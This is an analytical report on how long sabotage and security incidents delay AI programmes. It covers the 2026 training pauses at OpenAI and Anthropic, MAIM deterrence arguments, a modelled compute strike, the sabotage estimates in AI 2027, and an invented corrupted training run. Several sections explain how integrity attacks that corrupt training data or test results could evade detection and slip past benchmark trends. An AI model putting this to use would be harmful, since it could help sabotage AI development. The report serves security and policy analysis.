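| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a new base model | More than a month |

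The first pause followed an incident in July that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it quantified neither the cost nor the delays. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's executives gave the press no estimate of the delay and that one of them said things were still far from back to normal.

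The two-week pause was only part of the interruption. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest runs were still on hold while smaller training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It is unclear whether the large run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. If it had begun, it could have continued from a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and lost only the waiting time.

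OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The company moved many researchers and much computing power to safety work, so it may have lost few computing hours, even though the paused models lost two weeks of training.

The lasting effect of new monitoring may outweigh that of the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. A fixed computing budget would then do 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the work it did before. Over twelve weeks, that loss of one sixth equals a complete stop of two weeks. The estimate varies widely between workloads, and a company that keeps adding processors may hardly notice the loss.

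OpenAI paused work again in September and resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company used the time to test its defences and repair the flaws it found. This pause covered more of the work than the summer one but was shorter. OpenAI may have recovered faster because it had already rebuilt so much in August, but two cases are too few to tell.

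Anthropic gave less precise dates. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and that most RL had since resumed. Nolan (2026) also reported a pause of several weeks. Some environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting new monitoring software.

The same post describes two earlier interruptions unrelated to these incidents. In February Anthropic found a fault in the training of its Mythos Preview model, discarded three days of training and restarted from a checkpoint. This is a rare published figure for the time lost in returning to a clean state. The loss depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the fault. If it had gone unnoticed for a month, the company would have had to discard a month of training or keep a flawed model, and a victim of an integrity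 attack would face the same choice.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. The environments' builders used the time to test and fix them, and the company flagged problems in over 10% of them. The freeze may have delayed later models by less than a month, or saved time overall, if the faults would otherwise have ruined a training run.

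The delay to pre-training is closest to the effect of a hostile attack. Anthropic put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It disclosed the delay in the filing for its stock-market listing, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. Anthropic was warning investors about risks, so it had a reason to mention every delay but no obvious reason to invent one.

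A hostile attack could easily cause a longer delay than these halts did. OpenAI and Anthropic could question the staff who set up the tests and read the records of what happened, while the team at Bath never learned how its intruders had gained full control of the machine. An outside attacker may also return during the repairs. But the delay could also be shorter, because both companies used the halts to raise their standards well beyond repairing the original fault, and a company under attack and afraid of falling behind might have restarted sooner.

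### Whether later releases came late

OpenAI acknowledged on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who had already spoken of "plans to delay the release". If these statements are accurate, there was some delay. But Axios also noted that the timing of the release had been unclear before the pause, so there is no planned date from which to calculate the length of the delay.

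AFP reported that Astra's release began on 3 September. The Hugging Face incident happened in July, so it cannot have delayed the release by more than about two months. Astra was not involved in the incident, and some of the wait would probably have occurred without it, because OpenAI had separately found signs that the model's skill at cyberattacks might require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic released a model called Fable 5.1 at about the time it disclosed its pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues plausibly that the model had probably finished training some time before, and that the company had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. The pause would then have affected only later models, so the timing of this release doesn't show that the pause caused no delay. Similarly, the RL run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for future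 versions of Astra, so the September release is no evidence about the effect of that hold.

Comparing the two companies does not help much either, because they paused similar work in the same summer and neither can serve as an undisturbed comparison for the other. A third company might, but only if it had not tightened its own security in response to news about the first two.

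## Modelled attacks on AI development

The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted days or weeks, and no enemy imposed them. Nobody has yet observed a government trying to delay a rival's AI programme for years, so estimates of that effect come from models and argument. These estimates became important in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, summarises their prediction: great powers that fear for their survival will launch cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

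Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If each government expects the other to wreck its project, neither gains much by racing.

This reasoning depends on the length of the delay. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States. If that is right, an attack that delayed the leading American developer by two months would leave it ahead, but a year's delay would put it behind.

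### Denial or delay

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably enough to deter anyone. A nuclear strike is almost certain to devastate its target, but attacks on AI projects are untested. The victim could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere, and computing spread over many sites would be harder to disrupt. They add that cyberattacks alone may not completely prevent AI development, but they do not estimate how long attacks would delay it. Even an attack that fell far short of preventing development could delay it by years.

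The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, looks in more detail at how a victim would recover. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers track a model's performance so closely that they would plausibly notice interference before training ended. They could then return to the last good version, losing some progress at most. For malware that destroys hardware, MIRI cites Stuxnet, which it says probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is more varied than Stuxnet's targets and belongs to many organisations, and its operators could stop an attack by turning off the power.

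The 11% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the delay depended less on the share of centrifuges lost than on what Iran would otherwise have done. The argument that a developer can return to a good version is stronger, but it holds only if the developer knows which version is good, and an integrity attack such as Fast16 makes that hard to tell.

MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises in which players act out a race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. *Refining MAIM* reports that espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes had not halted AI development in any game its author had seen, but calls this a limited sample. The evidence is also limited because somebody running an exercise has to decide how much each attack achieves, so the games show what their organisers and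 players expect of sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently, because some advances do not need big computer clusters in particular places. It says deterrence could still hold back the most advanced systems for a while.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept that attacks would only delay AI development, and argue that a delay is enough. They hope that MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on arrangements they can verify. They also think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for "months or years", but give no calculation. MIRI objects that a delay would not deter a state that believed its survival was at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that expected repeated and escalating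 sabotage would not, in practice, race at all costs.

They add that the threat would slow a rival even if nobody carried it out, because protecting a project takes money and effort away from research. OpenAI's extra monitoring suggests that this effect is real. It complicates any estimate of the delay, because a programme that has already slowed down to protect itself has a later T₀, the date it would reach the milestone without an attack. A successful attack may then add little delay, even though the threat has already set the programme back by months.

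The two sides disagree less about the kind of effect than about its size and whether it would deter anyone. In 2025 there was little evidence to settle the question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a list of about 400 research questions from MIRI, still included how effective the main methods of sabotage are and how long a country would need to build an AI data centre or make its own chips.

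### A model of strikes on computing power

A 2026 model quantifies the physical version of the threat. Its author had ties to both sides of the debate. Delaney gave the author advice, and the author wrote a disclaimer that the views were not those of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

The milestone is a fixed amount of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, every existing chip provides twice as much effective compute. The author takes the required amounts from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race to superintelligence. One threshold is for AI that surpasses human AI researchers and another is for superintelligence.

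The baseline starts from a forecast of the world's computing power by Romeo Dean, one of the contributors to *AI 2027*. The author divides this total between countries, giving China about 14% at first and 9% by the time of the strike, assuming that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. A second model, also from the AI Futures Project, estimates how fast algorithms improve, which depends on computing power because researchers need it for experiments. Together, the forecast and the model give T₀, the date on which the country reaches the milestone if nobody attacks.

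The author then removes part of the country's computing power on the date of the strike and reruns the calculation. In some versions the strike also destroys chip factories, or the attacker keeps destroying new data centres. The second run gives a later date, T₁, and the delay is the difference between T₁ and the date from the first run.

This method avoids one fault of the official forecasts for Iran and North Korea, where different people made the two forecasts at different times. Both dates rest on the same assumptions, so an error in the assumed pace of AI progress shifts both and partly cancels out in the estimated delay. Errors about the victim's recovery do not cancel, because recovery affects only T₁.

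| Target | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90% of present computing power, once | Little delay |
| Chip production | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Both together | Peak delay only a little longer, but later attacks stay effective |
| Both, followed by destruction of 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delays |

The author summarises the delays as roughly one to five years. No version of the model gives a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. By then the target country has most of the chips it needs, so destroying the factories causes much less delay. In the model, AI is also speeding up its own development at that stage, and better algorithms make up for missing hardware. Early attacks cause the longest delays, but they come when the attacker has the least evidence that the rival's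 project is dangerous.

These figures assume the strike succeeds, because the model starts from the share of computing power destroyed and does not estimate how likely an attacker is to destroy that much. The author thinks a Chinese strike on the United States would be almost infeasible, so the longer delays for the American programme are particularly hypothetical. The model also assumes the victim keeps to its original building plans at any cost. The delay would be longer if private investors withdrew after the attack and the government did not replace their money.

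### Why replacement decides the answer

It may seem strange that destroying 90% of a country's computing power causes little delay. A simpler calculation shows where the result comes from. Suppose computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year without an attack. If the amount on the day of the strike is 1, then t years later it would have been

C₀(t) = 2.5ᵗ

A strike destroys 90%, leaving 0.1. Let φ be the share of the planned additions that still arrive afterwards. The country then has

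C₁(t) = 0.1 + φ(2.5ᵗ − 1)

To find how far behind it is, we ask when the undisturbed programme would have had the same amount:

D(t) = t − ln C₁(t) / ln 2.5

| Share of planned additions that still arrive (φ) | Time behind one year after the strike | Time behind two years after | Time behind in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Half | 14 months | 11 months | 9 months |
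| One tenth | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

The first row applies if every chip on order arrives and goes into use as planned. Chips equal to 1.5 times the original stock arrive within a year, so losing 90% of the original soon matters little. The last row applies if growth depends on what survives. For example, if a company pays for new chips with the revenue from its old ones, losing 90% of them would leave it able to afford only a tenth of the additions. The last row also applies if the attacker destroys 90% of each new delivery, which helps explain why continual attacks have the largest effect in the 2026 model.

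In the long run, the time lost is ln(1/φ) / ln 2.5, which doesn't depend on the share of chips destroyed on the first day. Even in the short run, that share has a limited effect if all deliveries continue. A year after a strike that destroys 50% of the chips, the country is about three months behind. The delay is six months if the strike destroys 90%, and only about six and a half months if it destroys 99%.

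By the same arithmetic, chip production is a more important target than existing chips. If deliveries stop for one year and then resume at the planned rate, the country misses out on chips equal to 1.5 times its present stock, compared with the 90% of that stock lost in the strike on existing chips. Two years after the attack on production, the country is still three and a half months behind, rather than two months behind. The delay would be much longer if the factories needed several years to recover.

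The estimated delay therefore depends mainly on φ, and there are good arguments for both high and low values. Manufacturers would probably still deliver chips already on order. But chips need buildings and electricity, and if the strike destroyed the halls meant for next year's chips, their installation would be delayed. Investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new halls, while a frightened government might pay for more halls than originally planned. The estimates for Iran after the bombing of June 2025 involved a similar uncertainty.

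The delay also depends on the type of milestone. The table measures how much computing power the country has at a given moment, but training a model takes an accumulated amount of computing, so the programme also has to make up what it missed after the strike. If every delivery continues and the milestone is a total amount of computing since the strike, the programme is about five months late after one year and four months late after two, so the loss fades more slowly than in the table. For the same loss of chips, the 2026 model would give somewhat longer delays than this calculation, because in that model fewer experiments slow progress in algorithms.

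### Pooling the surviving computers

A government could also reduce the delay by giving the leading company most of the country's surviving computing power. In one version of the 2026 model, that company gets nine tenths of it, and nine tenths of everything built later, all for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both data centres and chip production. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading project can end up further along than it would have been without the attack.

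A strike on a country's computers can leave its leading AI company with more computing power for research than before, if the government pools the surviving computers for that company's use. Suppose the company owns a third of the country's computing power (an assumption made here) and uses 63% of it for research and training, since the model's baseline starts with 37% going to customers. Its research then uses 21% of the national total. If a strike destroys half of all the computers and the government pools nine tenths of the rest, the company has 45% of the original total for research, more than twice as much as before. It ends up with less than before only if the strike destroys more than about 77% of the computers. If the strike destroys 90%, the company has 9% of the original total, so it has lost a little over half of its research computing.

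Such a transfer would be less smooth in practice, because the surviving machines may be of different types and far apart, and the company would lose its customers' payments. A deeper problem is that a government that feared losing the race might have pooled its computers without any attack. The model's author says that the fears that would motivate a strike would also motivate nationalisation. If pooling would have happened anyway, it belongs in the baseline as well and does not offset the damage. If the attack brought pooling forward by a year, only that year's gain counts as adaptation.

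### The sabotage figures in AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, two governments sabotage each other's leading AI projects, including through cyberattacks. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much this slows each project. The slowdown is a percentage reduction in the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes because AI systems do part of it. A 10% slowdown leaves the multiplier 10% lower than it would have been without the sabotage.

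| Date | Slowdown of the Chinese project | Its research multiplier | Slowdown of the American project | Its research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1.5 | 1% | 2 |
| April 2027 | 3% | 4 | 2% | 5 |
| August 2027 | 10% | 10 | 3% | 25 |
| December 2027 | 40% | 200 | 5% | 1,000 |

The estimates for 2024 and 2025 are below 1%. Dean expects sabotage in 2026 to consist of minor attempts to corrupt training data. In 2027 the attackers first try to remain hidden, because an undiscovered fault can disrupt a project for weeks or months. Later they care less about secrecy. China moves its researchers to an isolated site with extreme security, but the American systems are so much better at hacking that they still cause a 40% slowdown by December. Dean tentatively expects defence to gain the advantage over attack in 2028.

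Dean's worked example does not match the table. In the example, the American multiplier in August 2027 is 25 and would have been 27.78 without China's effect. That is a 10% reduction, but 10% is the table's figure for the American effect on China. The table gives 3% for China's effect on America, and with that figure the multiplier would otherwise have been about 25.8.

A 40% slowdown also amounts to a delay of only about 18 days, if growth was steady. By Dean's figures, the Chinese multiplier would have been about 11 in August and 333 in December without sabotage. At a steady exponential rate between those dates, it would have passed 200, the level it reached with sabotage, about 18 days before the end of the period. The 5% slowdown of the American project amounts to about two days.

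At a multiplier of 200 instead of 333, the Chinese project loses in one month what would be 133 months, or about 11 years, of research at the ordinary human pace. The calendar delay is still short because research in the scenario accelerates so fast that the project makes up the loss almost at once. If the acceleration is slower than Dean assumes, the same percentage slowdown would cause a longer delay. If progress were otherwise constant, a 40% slowdown lasting a year would delay the project by nearly five months.

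The evidence for these percentages is thin. In January 2025 Dean polled ten participants in an online session on AI security, asking how much better at hacking the American AI would need to be for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. Hacking ability here means the length of the tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a team of five top professionals. The pooled answer was about 23 times, and Dean interprets the result as a 33% slowdown for an advantage of 10 to 50 times. In his forecast, the American advantage grows from four times in August 2027 to 50 times in December.

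That makes 40% a reasonable extension of the poll, but the poll question didn't specify how well the victim defends itself. When Dean used similar polls to estimate whether an AI could escape from its data centre, he lowered the results to allow for extreme security. He describes no such adjustment for sabotage, although the Chinese site has extreme security by then. It is also unclear whether the 40% includes what China loses by isolating its researchers from one another. If China isolates them in response to American hacking, that loss is part of the threat's total effect, even in months when no attack succeeds.

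Dean's forecast and the 2026 model are not independent checks on each other, because the model uses his forecast of computing power and his colleagues' model of software progress. They support different kinds of claim, since the model calculates the effect of a given loss of hardware, whereas Dean's percentages are judgements about how much the attackers would achieve.

### When the hardware survives

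According to the 2026 modelling study, nobody knows how much cyberattacks would slow a rival's AI development, but a few physical strikes would be far more provocative and so, presumably, less likely. The model's results do not carry over to cyberattacks, which can destroy equipment, as Stuxnet did, but can also leave every chip intact and damage the data, the code or the developers' confidence in them.

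If an attack only stops work, growth in computing power helps the victim catch up. Suppose an attack stops all training and research for three months, but new chips keep arriving on schedule and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The programme loses about three and a half months of computing at its original rate. A year after the attack began, it has 2.5 times as much computing power, and the total computing it has done is only about six weeks behind where it would have been. But more chips help only if computing is what limits the programme. If it needs a series of experiments, each designed from the results of the last, it may still finish three months late.

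Damage to algorithms behaves differently. Suppose that effective compute grows fivefold a year, 2.5-fold from more chips and twofold from better methods. False test results lead the developers to reject a new method that would have made every chip 25% more productive. Their effective compute is then 20% lower than it would have been, and the programme is

ln 1.25 / ln 5 ≈ 0.14 years

or about seven weeks behind. It stays that far behind until somebody discovers the mistake or finds the method again, because the missing improvement would have applied to every new chip as well. If the attacker had destroyed 20% of the chips instead, and deliveries had continued, the programme would be about 19 days behind after one year and a week behind after two. Whether an attacker could choose which discovery to suppress is another matter. The makers of Fast16 apparently knew which software their target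 used and what kind of calculation it ran, but a saboteur of AI research would have to recognise an important idea before the researchers did.

The usual recovery methods also work less well when the victim no longer trusts its systems. Moving a training run to another data centre gets around broken hardware, but it also copies any corrupted data and code. Pooling has the same weakness if the new machines run the compromised software. The victim has to find out when the damage began, and may have to check material that the attacker never touched, so being able to restart from an earlier version, as MIRI points out, does not set a fixed limit on the delay. Anthropic discarded three days of work when it found a fault of its own, but it knew what had gone wrong.

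An attacker would struggle to sustain the continual destruction in the 2026 model through cyberattacks, because each attack exposes a weakness that the victim can repair. The author expects that, after a few serious incidents, the large companies might disconnect their most sensitive computers from outside networks, divide up their developers and screen their staff. These measures would reduce the effect of the next attack but also slow the companies' researchers, perhaps permanently.

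The effect of a theft depends on whose progress one measures. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a model's weights can count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The theft may not delay the victim at all. In Dean's scenario, however, China is about six months behind until it steals the best American model in early 2027, and a thief who can use such a model may close much of that gap at once. For deterrence, this could matter as much as a six-month delay to the leader, but an estimate based on the leader's schedule would not include it.

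## What the cases show about testing an estimate

Outsiders can examine how someone estimated a delay, even though they can't observe the delay itself. The cases differ a good deal in how much there was to examine. The ranges below for BESSY II and the AI developers' pauses are lengths of interruption, because no one has published a delay figure for either.

| Case | Damage | What outsiders could observe | Range of estimates | Adaptation | Main source of disagreement |
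|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Inspectors' counts and uranium totals | No delay to five years or more | New machines, more output from each | How many cascades Iran would otherwise have run |
| Fast16, from 2005 | False simulation results | Only the code | No figure | Perhaps a return to older software | Whether there was an active programme |
| North Korea's missiles, 2014–17 | Perhaps some test launches | Launches and failures | No delay to several years | A different engine | How often a new missile fails anyway |
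| Natanz assembly hall, 2020 | One building and its equipment | Satellite images, inspectors' counts | Several months to two years | An interim assembly centre | How much the hall would have produced |
| Natanz blackout, 2021 | Power supply, unknown number of centrifuges | Inspectors' reports | Up to nine months, for repairs | Enrichment to 60% | Whether Iran would have gone to 60% anyway |
| BESSY II, 2023 | Computer systems | Dates when services returned | 18 days to about 13 months | A redesigned network | Which service counts as recovery |
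| Bombing of Iran, 2025 | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges, workshops, scientists | Satellite images | Months to "many years" | Perhaps hidden uranium, new tunnels | The milestone, and what survived |
| AI developers' pauses, 2026 | None | Company statements | 11 days to more than a month | More monitoring | What the original schedule was |
| Modelled strikes on AI computing | Chips and chip factories, in a model | Nothing yet | Little delay to about five years | Replacing and pooling chips | How many of the planned chips still arrive |

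Good data narrow an estimate of delay when the estimate is based on them. Stuxnet has the best physical record of any attack on a weapons programme in this report, but estimates of the delay it caused span one of the widest ranges. The longest estimates came without a published calculation. Those calculated from the inspectors' figures range only from no delay to about five months in producing enough uranium for one bomb.

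But they mostly reduce uncertainty about when the programme would reach its goal given the attack. In six of the nine cases, the main dispute is about what the programme would have done without the attack. The extent of the damage is a main point of dispute only for the 2025 bombing.

### Eight tests for an estimate

These disputes suggest eight tests. An estimate should specify the milestone it concerns and when the programme would have reached it without the attack. It should show that the damage was on the critical path, account for how the victim adapted, and exclude delays from failures that would have happened anyway. It should give a range and identify the assumption that affects that range most. It should also disclose any interest its author has in the result and include a prediction that later data could refute.

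A quick way to check whether an estimate specifies a milestone and a counterfactual is to ask whether two people who agreed on every fact could still give different figures. After the bombing of Iran, one could say "months", thinking of a single bomb, and the other "many years", thinking of the enrichment industry. With Stuxnet, they could agree on the milestone and on every kilogram Iran produced, and still differ by five months because they assumed different numbers of working cascades. An estimate that gives only the later date, as Meir Dagan's did, is not an estimate of delay.

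The critical path matters because analysts tend to count what they can see, such as centrifuges, which may not be what was holding up the programme. If analysts don't know what else the programme still had to finish, it is better to say only that it lost two months of uranium production in the attack. They have no evidence that the bomb was also delayed by two months.

Victims also rarely just repair what they lost, and their response can shorten or lengthen the delay. So the author has to state what response the estimate is based on, and revise the estimate when the victim responds differently.

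Subtracting ordinary failures can remove much of an attack's apparent effect. At the failure rate that officials reported for Natanz, about 150 of the thousand centrifuges lost in the winter of 2009–10 would have broken anyway. Seven of the Musudan missile's eight launches failed. A normal failure rate of 50 to 70% would mean four to six failures without sabotage, leaving one to three that sabotage might explain. A claim that sabotage delayed the missile by several years would have to rest on those few failures, or on damage that outsiders did not see.

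A range is most useful when the reader can tell what produces it. American officials estimated that Stuxnet caused a delay of "18 months to two years", but nobody outside the government knows which assumption separates the two ends. CSIS's estimate after the bombing was more useful because it gave two cases, one in which Iran kept its enriched uranium and one in which it lost most of it. A reader who later learns what happened to the uranium will know which case to use. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that uncertain numbers are worth publishing, because specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree.

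A source's interests can bias its estimate in either direction, and the direction is not always obvious. An attacker may exaggerate a success to please its government, or play it down so that the victim keeps using the same software. A company may tell the public that an attack did little harm and tell a court that it did a great deal. Knowing the source's interest shows which assumptions to check first, although it does not correct the figure. When an attacker judges its own operation, the first assumption to check is usually how quickly the victim recovers.

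The last test is harder to pass than it sounds, because later data can't refute a delay directly. The prediction has to be about something else, such as when the programme will reach its goal given the attack, or how many machines will be running by a given month. The ALMA observatory passed easily by naming a date for its return to service. The American estimate of nine to 12 months for an Iranian weapon has no fixed starting date, so it could be repeated for years whether or not it was right.

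No published estimate in these cases passes all eight.

| Estimate | What it does well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Langner on Stuxnet: two years | Gives a reason that others can examine | A milestone and a range; enrichment did not wait for the clean-up |
| US officials on Stuxnet: 18 months to two years | Gives a range; may draw on secret intelligence | A published method; the officials were judging their own operation |
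| Jones on Stuxnet: no delay | Names a milestone; uses actual output, which includes adaptation; anyone can redo the sums | An allowance for growth that Iran may have missed |
| Advocates of sabotage on North Korea: several years | Names a milestone | A counterfactual and a normal failure rate |
| CSIS on the bombing: one to three months, or six to 12 or more | Names a milestone; shows which assumption matters most | A date on which anyone could check it |
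| The 2026 model of strikes on AI: about one to five years | Gets both dates from one method; tries several responses | The chance that a strike succeeds |

Jones's work is the easiest to criticise, largely because he published all the information needed to check it. The officials' figure may be closer to the truth, but outsiders cannot check. The tests therefore measure how far a reader can rely on an estimate without trusting its author, and an estimate that fails most of them could still be right.

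### An invented attack on a training run

This case is invented and its numbers are assumed. A company has six months of work left on training a large model when it discovers that an intruder has been corrupting the run for 30 days. It stops for 14 days to investigate, returns to the last clean checkpoint and spends 30 days redoing the lost work. From the restart, new security measures slow all work by 5% for 180 days, which adds another 9 days to the delay.

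Let I be the days of investigation, c the days of corrupted work, s the speed of retraining compared with the original run, a the slowdown from new security, M the days it lasts, and S the slack before the next stage. The delay is

D = I + c/s + aM − S

or zero if the slack is larger than the loss. With no slack, this gives

D = 14 + 30 + 0.05 × 180 = 53 days

The 30 corrupted days and the 30 days of retraining are one loss, and adding both would count it twice.

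The next stage is testing before release. Suppose the testers are busy with another model until 20 days after the planned end of training. Testing could not have started before then even without the attack, so an attack that delays the finished model by 53 days delays testing and release by only 33. Either figure would be accurate in a headline.

The delay also depends on how much work remained before the milestone. If the company had needed only 30 more days to finish the model, the new security would have added about three days instead of nine, for a total delay of 47 days.

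The company might notice the corruption earlier or later than this, and it might retrain faster by borrowing chips from other projects. The table is based on the assumption that doubling the number of chips would halve the retraining time.

| Corrupted work before discovery | Original speed, no slack | Original speed, 20 days' slack | Double speed, no slack | Double speed, 20 days' slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
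| 10 days | 33 days | 13 days | 28 days | 8 days |
| 30 days | 53 days | 33 days | 38 days | 18 days |
| 90 days | 113 days | 93 days | 68 days | 48 days |

The same kind of attack therefore delays the company by anything from 8 to 113 days. The estimate is most sensitive to the date of discovery. At the original speed, that date moves the result by 80 days, while slack moves it by 20 and the new security by nine. Borrowed chips save between 5 and 45 days, depending on how much work must be redone, but lending them delays another project, and a full account should include that delay.

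Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that sabotage which makes a model less capable is fairly easy to detect, because developers monitor performance and run tests. This gives some reason to expect early discovery of crude damage, as in the top row of the table. The bottom row is more realistic for damage small enough to pass as a disappointing run. The engineers who used the software that Fast16 corrupted may have been in that position.

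After 90 days, the company might also decide to keep a slightly flawed model. The delay would then be only the time spent on investigation and new security, about 23 days, but the product would be worse. An estimate that counts only days would make this look like a quick recovery. A fairer milestone would be a model of the planned quality.

The example still needs a counterfactual, and the company's own plan can serve as one if it is adjusted for the company's usual overruns. Suppose the company planned to finish the model 180 days after the discovery but took 233. If its earlier projects overran by 10%, this one would probably have taken 198 days without the attack, so the attack accounts for 35 days of delay instead of 53. This is the same correction as subtracting the centrifuges that would have broken anyway.

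The pace of the remaining work may also change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. If other teams' tools keep improving while the damaged run is stopped, the company may finish the remaining work faster than planned, which would shorten the delay. The calculation above assumes no such speedup.

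The company could check one prediction from the estimate within weeks. At 95% of the usual pace, 30 days of retraining take nearly 32, so the run should take about 46 days from the discovery to get back to where it had seemed to be. If it gets there on day 25, the company must have saved some of the corrupted work or found more chips, and the estimate of 53 days is too high.

### Whether outsiders could see the delay

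Outsiders would have to look for the delay in the models the company releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its straight-line fit to the 13 models that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026 shows the record rising by 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was closer to 15. At these rates, 53 days of progress equal about two points, and 33 days equal about 1.3 or 1.4.

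A difference of two points is too small to detect, because the 90% interval around Fable 5's score of 162.5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The next record is even harder to predict. For June 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval is eight points wide, and its lower edge is three points below the line, or about 80 days of progress. By mid-November the lower edge is three and a half points below the line, or about 90 days. A model that would otherwise have landed exactly on the line would therefore have to be about three months late before its score fell below the interval. Of the twelve delays in the table above, only the 113-day delay is clearly long enough, and the 93-day delay is borderline.

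The timing of releases is no more helpful. The 12 gaps between successive records in Epoch's list range from 16 to 104 days and happen to average 53. An attack that added 53 days to an average gap would make it 106 days, about as long as the longest on the list. The gaps also wouldn't show whether a particular company was late, because a rival could set a record in the meantime and the trend could continue unchanged.

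Models also score above or below the line for ordinary reasons. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro was about two points below it, as large a shortfall as the invented attack would cause. GPT-5 Pro was a stronger version of a model that OpenAI had released two months earlier, so sabotage is not needed to explain the shortfall. An analyst who searched the index for shortfalls of this size would raise false alarms.

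Astra, which OpenAI acknowledged delaying, comes close to a real test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166, slightly above the line's value of 165.3 for early September. Perhaps the delay was short, or perhaps OpenAI would have released an unusually strong model without it. The score is consistent with either, and someone who knew only the index would have had no reason to suspect a delay.

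Scores also change when Epoch re-estimates the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points, while the table for the later line gives it 153.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 in that table to 162 in Lee's article. A change of about a point is equivalent to nearly four weeks of progress, though neither model had changed. Analysts can avoid most of this problem by comparing models within one edition of the index.

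The ECI method has changed. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes the new statistical model, which is meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change may have moved some scores by more than a point. Globaia, an unofficial dashboard that uses Epoch's data, lists the original GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table lists it at 126. Globaia's figure is second-hand, but the difference is a reason not to mix editions.

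The latest record shows that a strong model can hide a delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 points by 11 November, above what the earlier trend predicted. The September line gives 168 for that week. If the two scales are comparable, Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. If an attack had delayed it by 53 days, outsiders would still have seen an acceleration and might well have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. The argument that Iran's rising output shows Stuxnet caused no delay has the same weakness.

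A long series can reveal a lasting change of pace only if the change is large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for breaks in the trend with four measures, including the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. It found that the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's measure showed a 40% acceleration six months later. Even with several years of public data and a near doubling of pace on the index, the measures still give different sizes and dates for the change. In the invented case, a 5% slowdown for 180 days would reduce progress by about a third of a point.

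### Records inside the company

The company's own records would do much better, because each term in the calculation leaves a trace.

| Part of the estimate | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| 30 days of retraining | Test results for every checkpoint, from a system the intruder could not reach |
| 14 days of investigation | Job logs that show when the run stopped and restarted |
| 9 days from new security | Time and computing used for similar tasks before and after |
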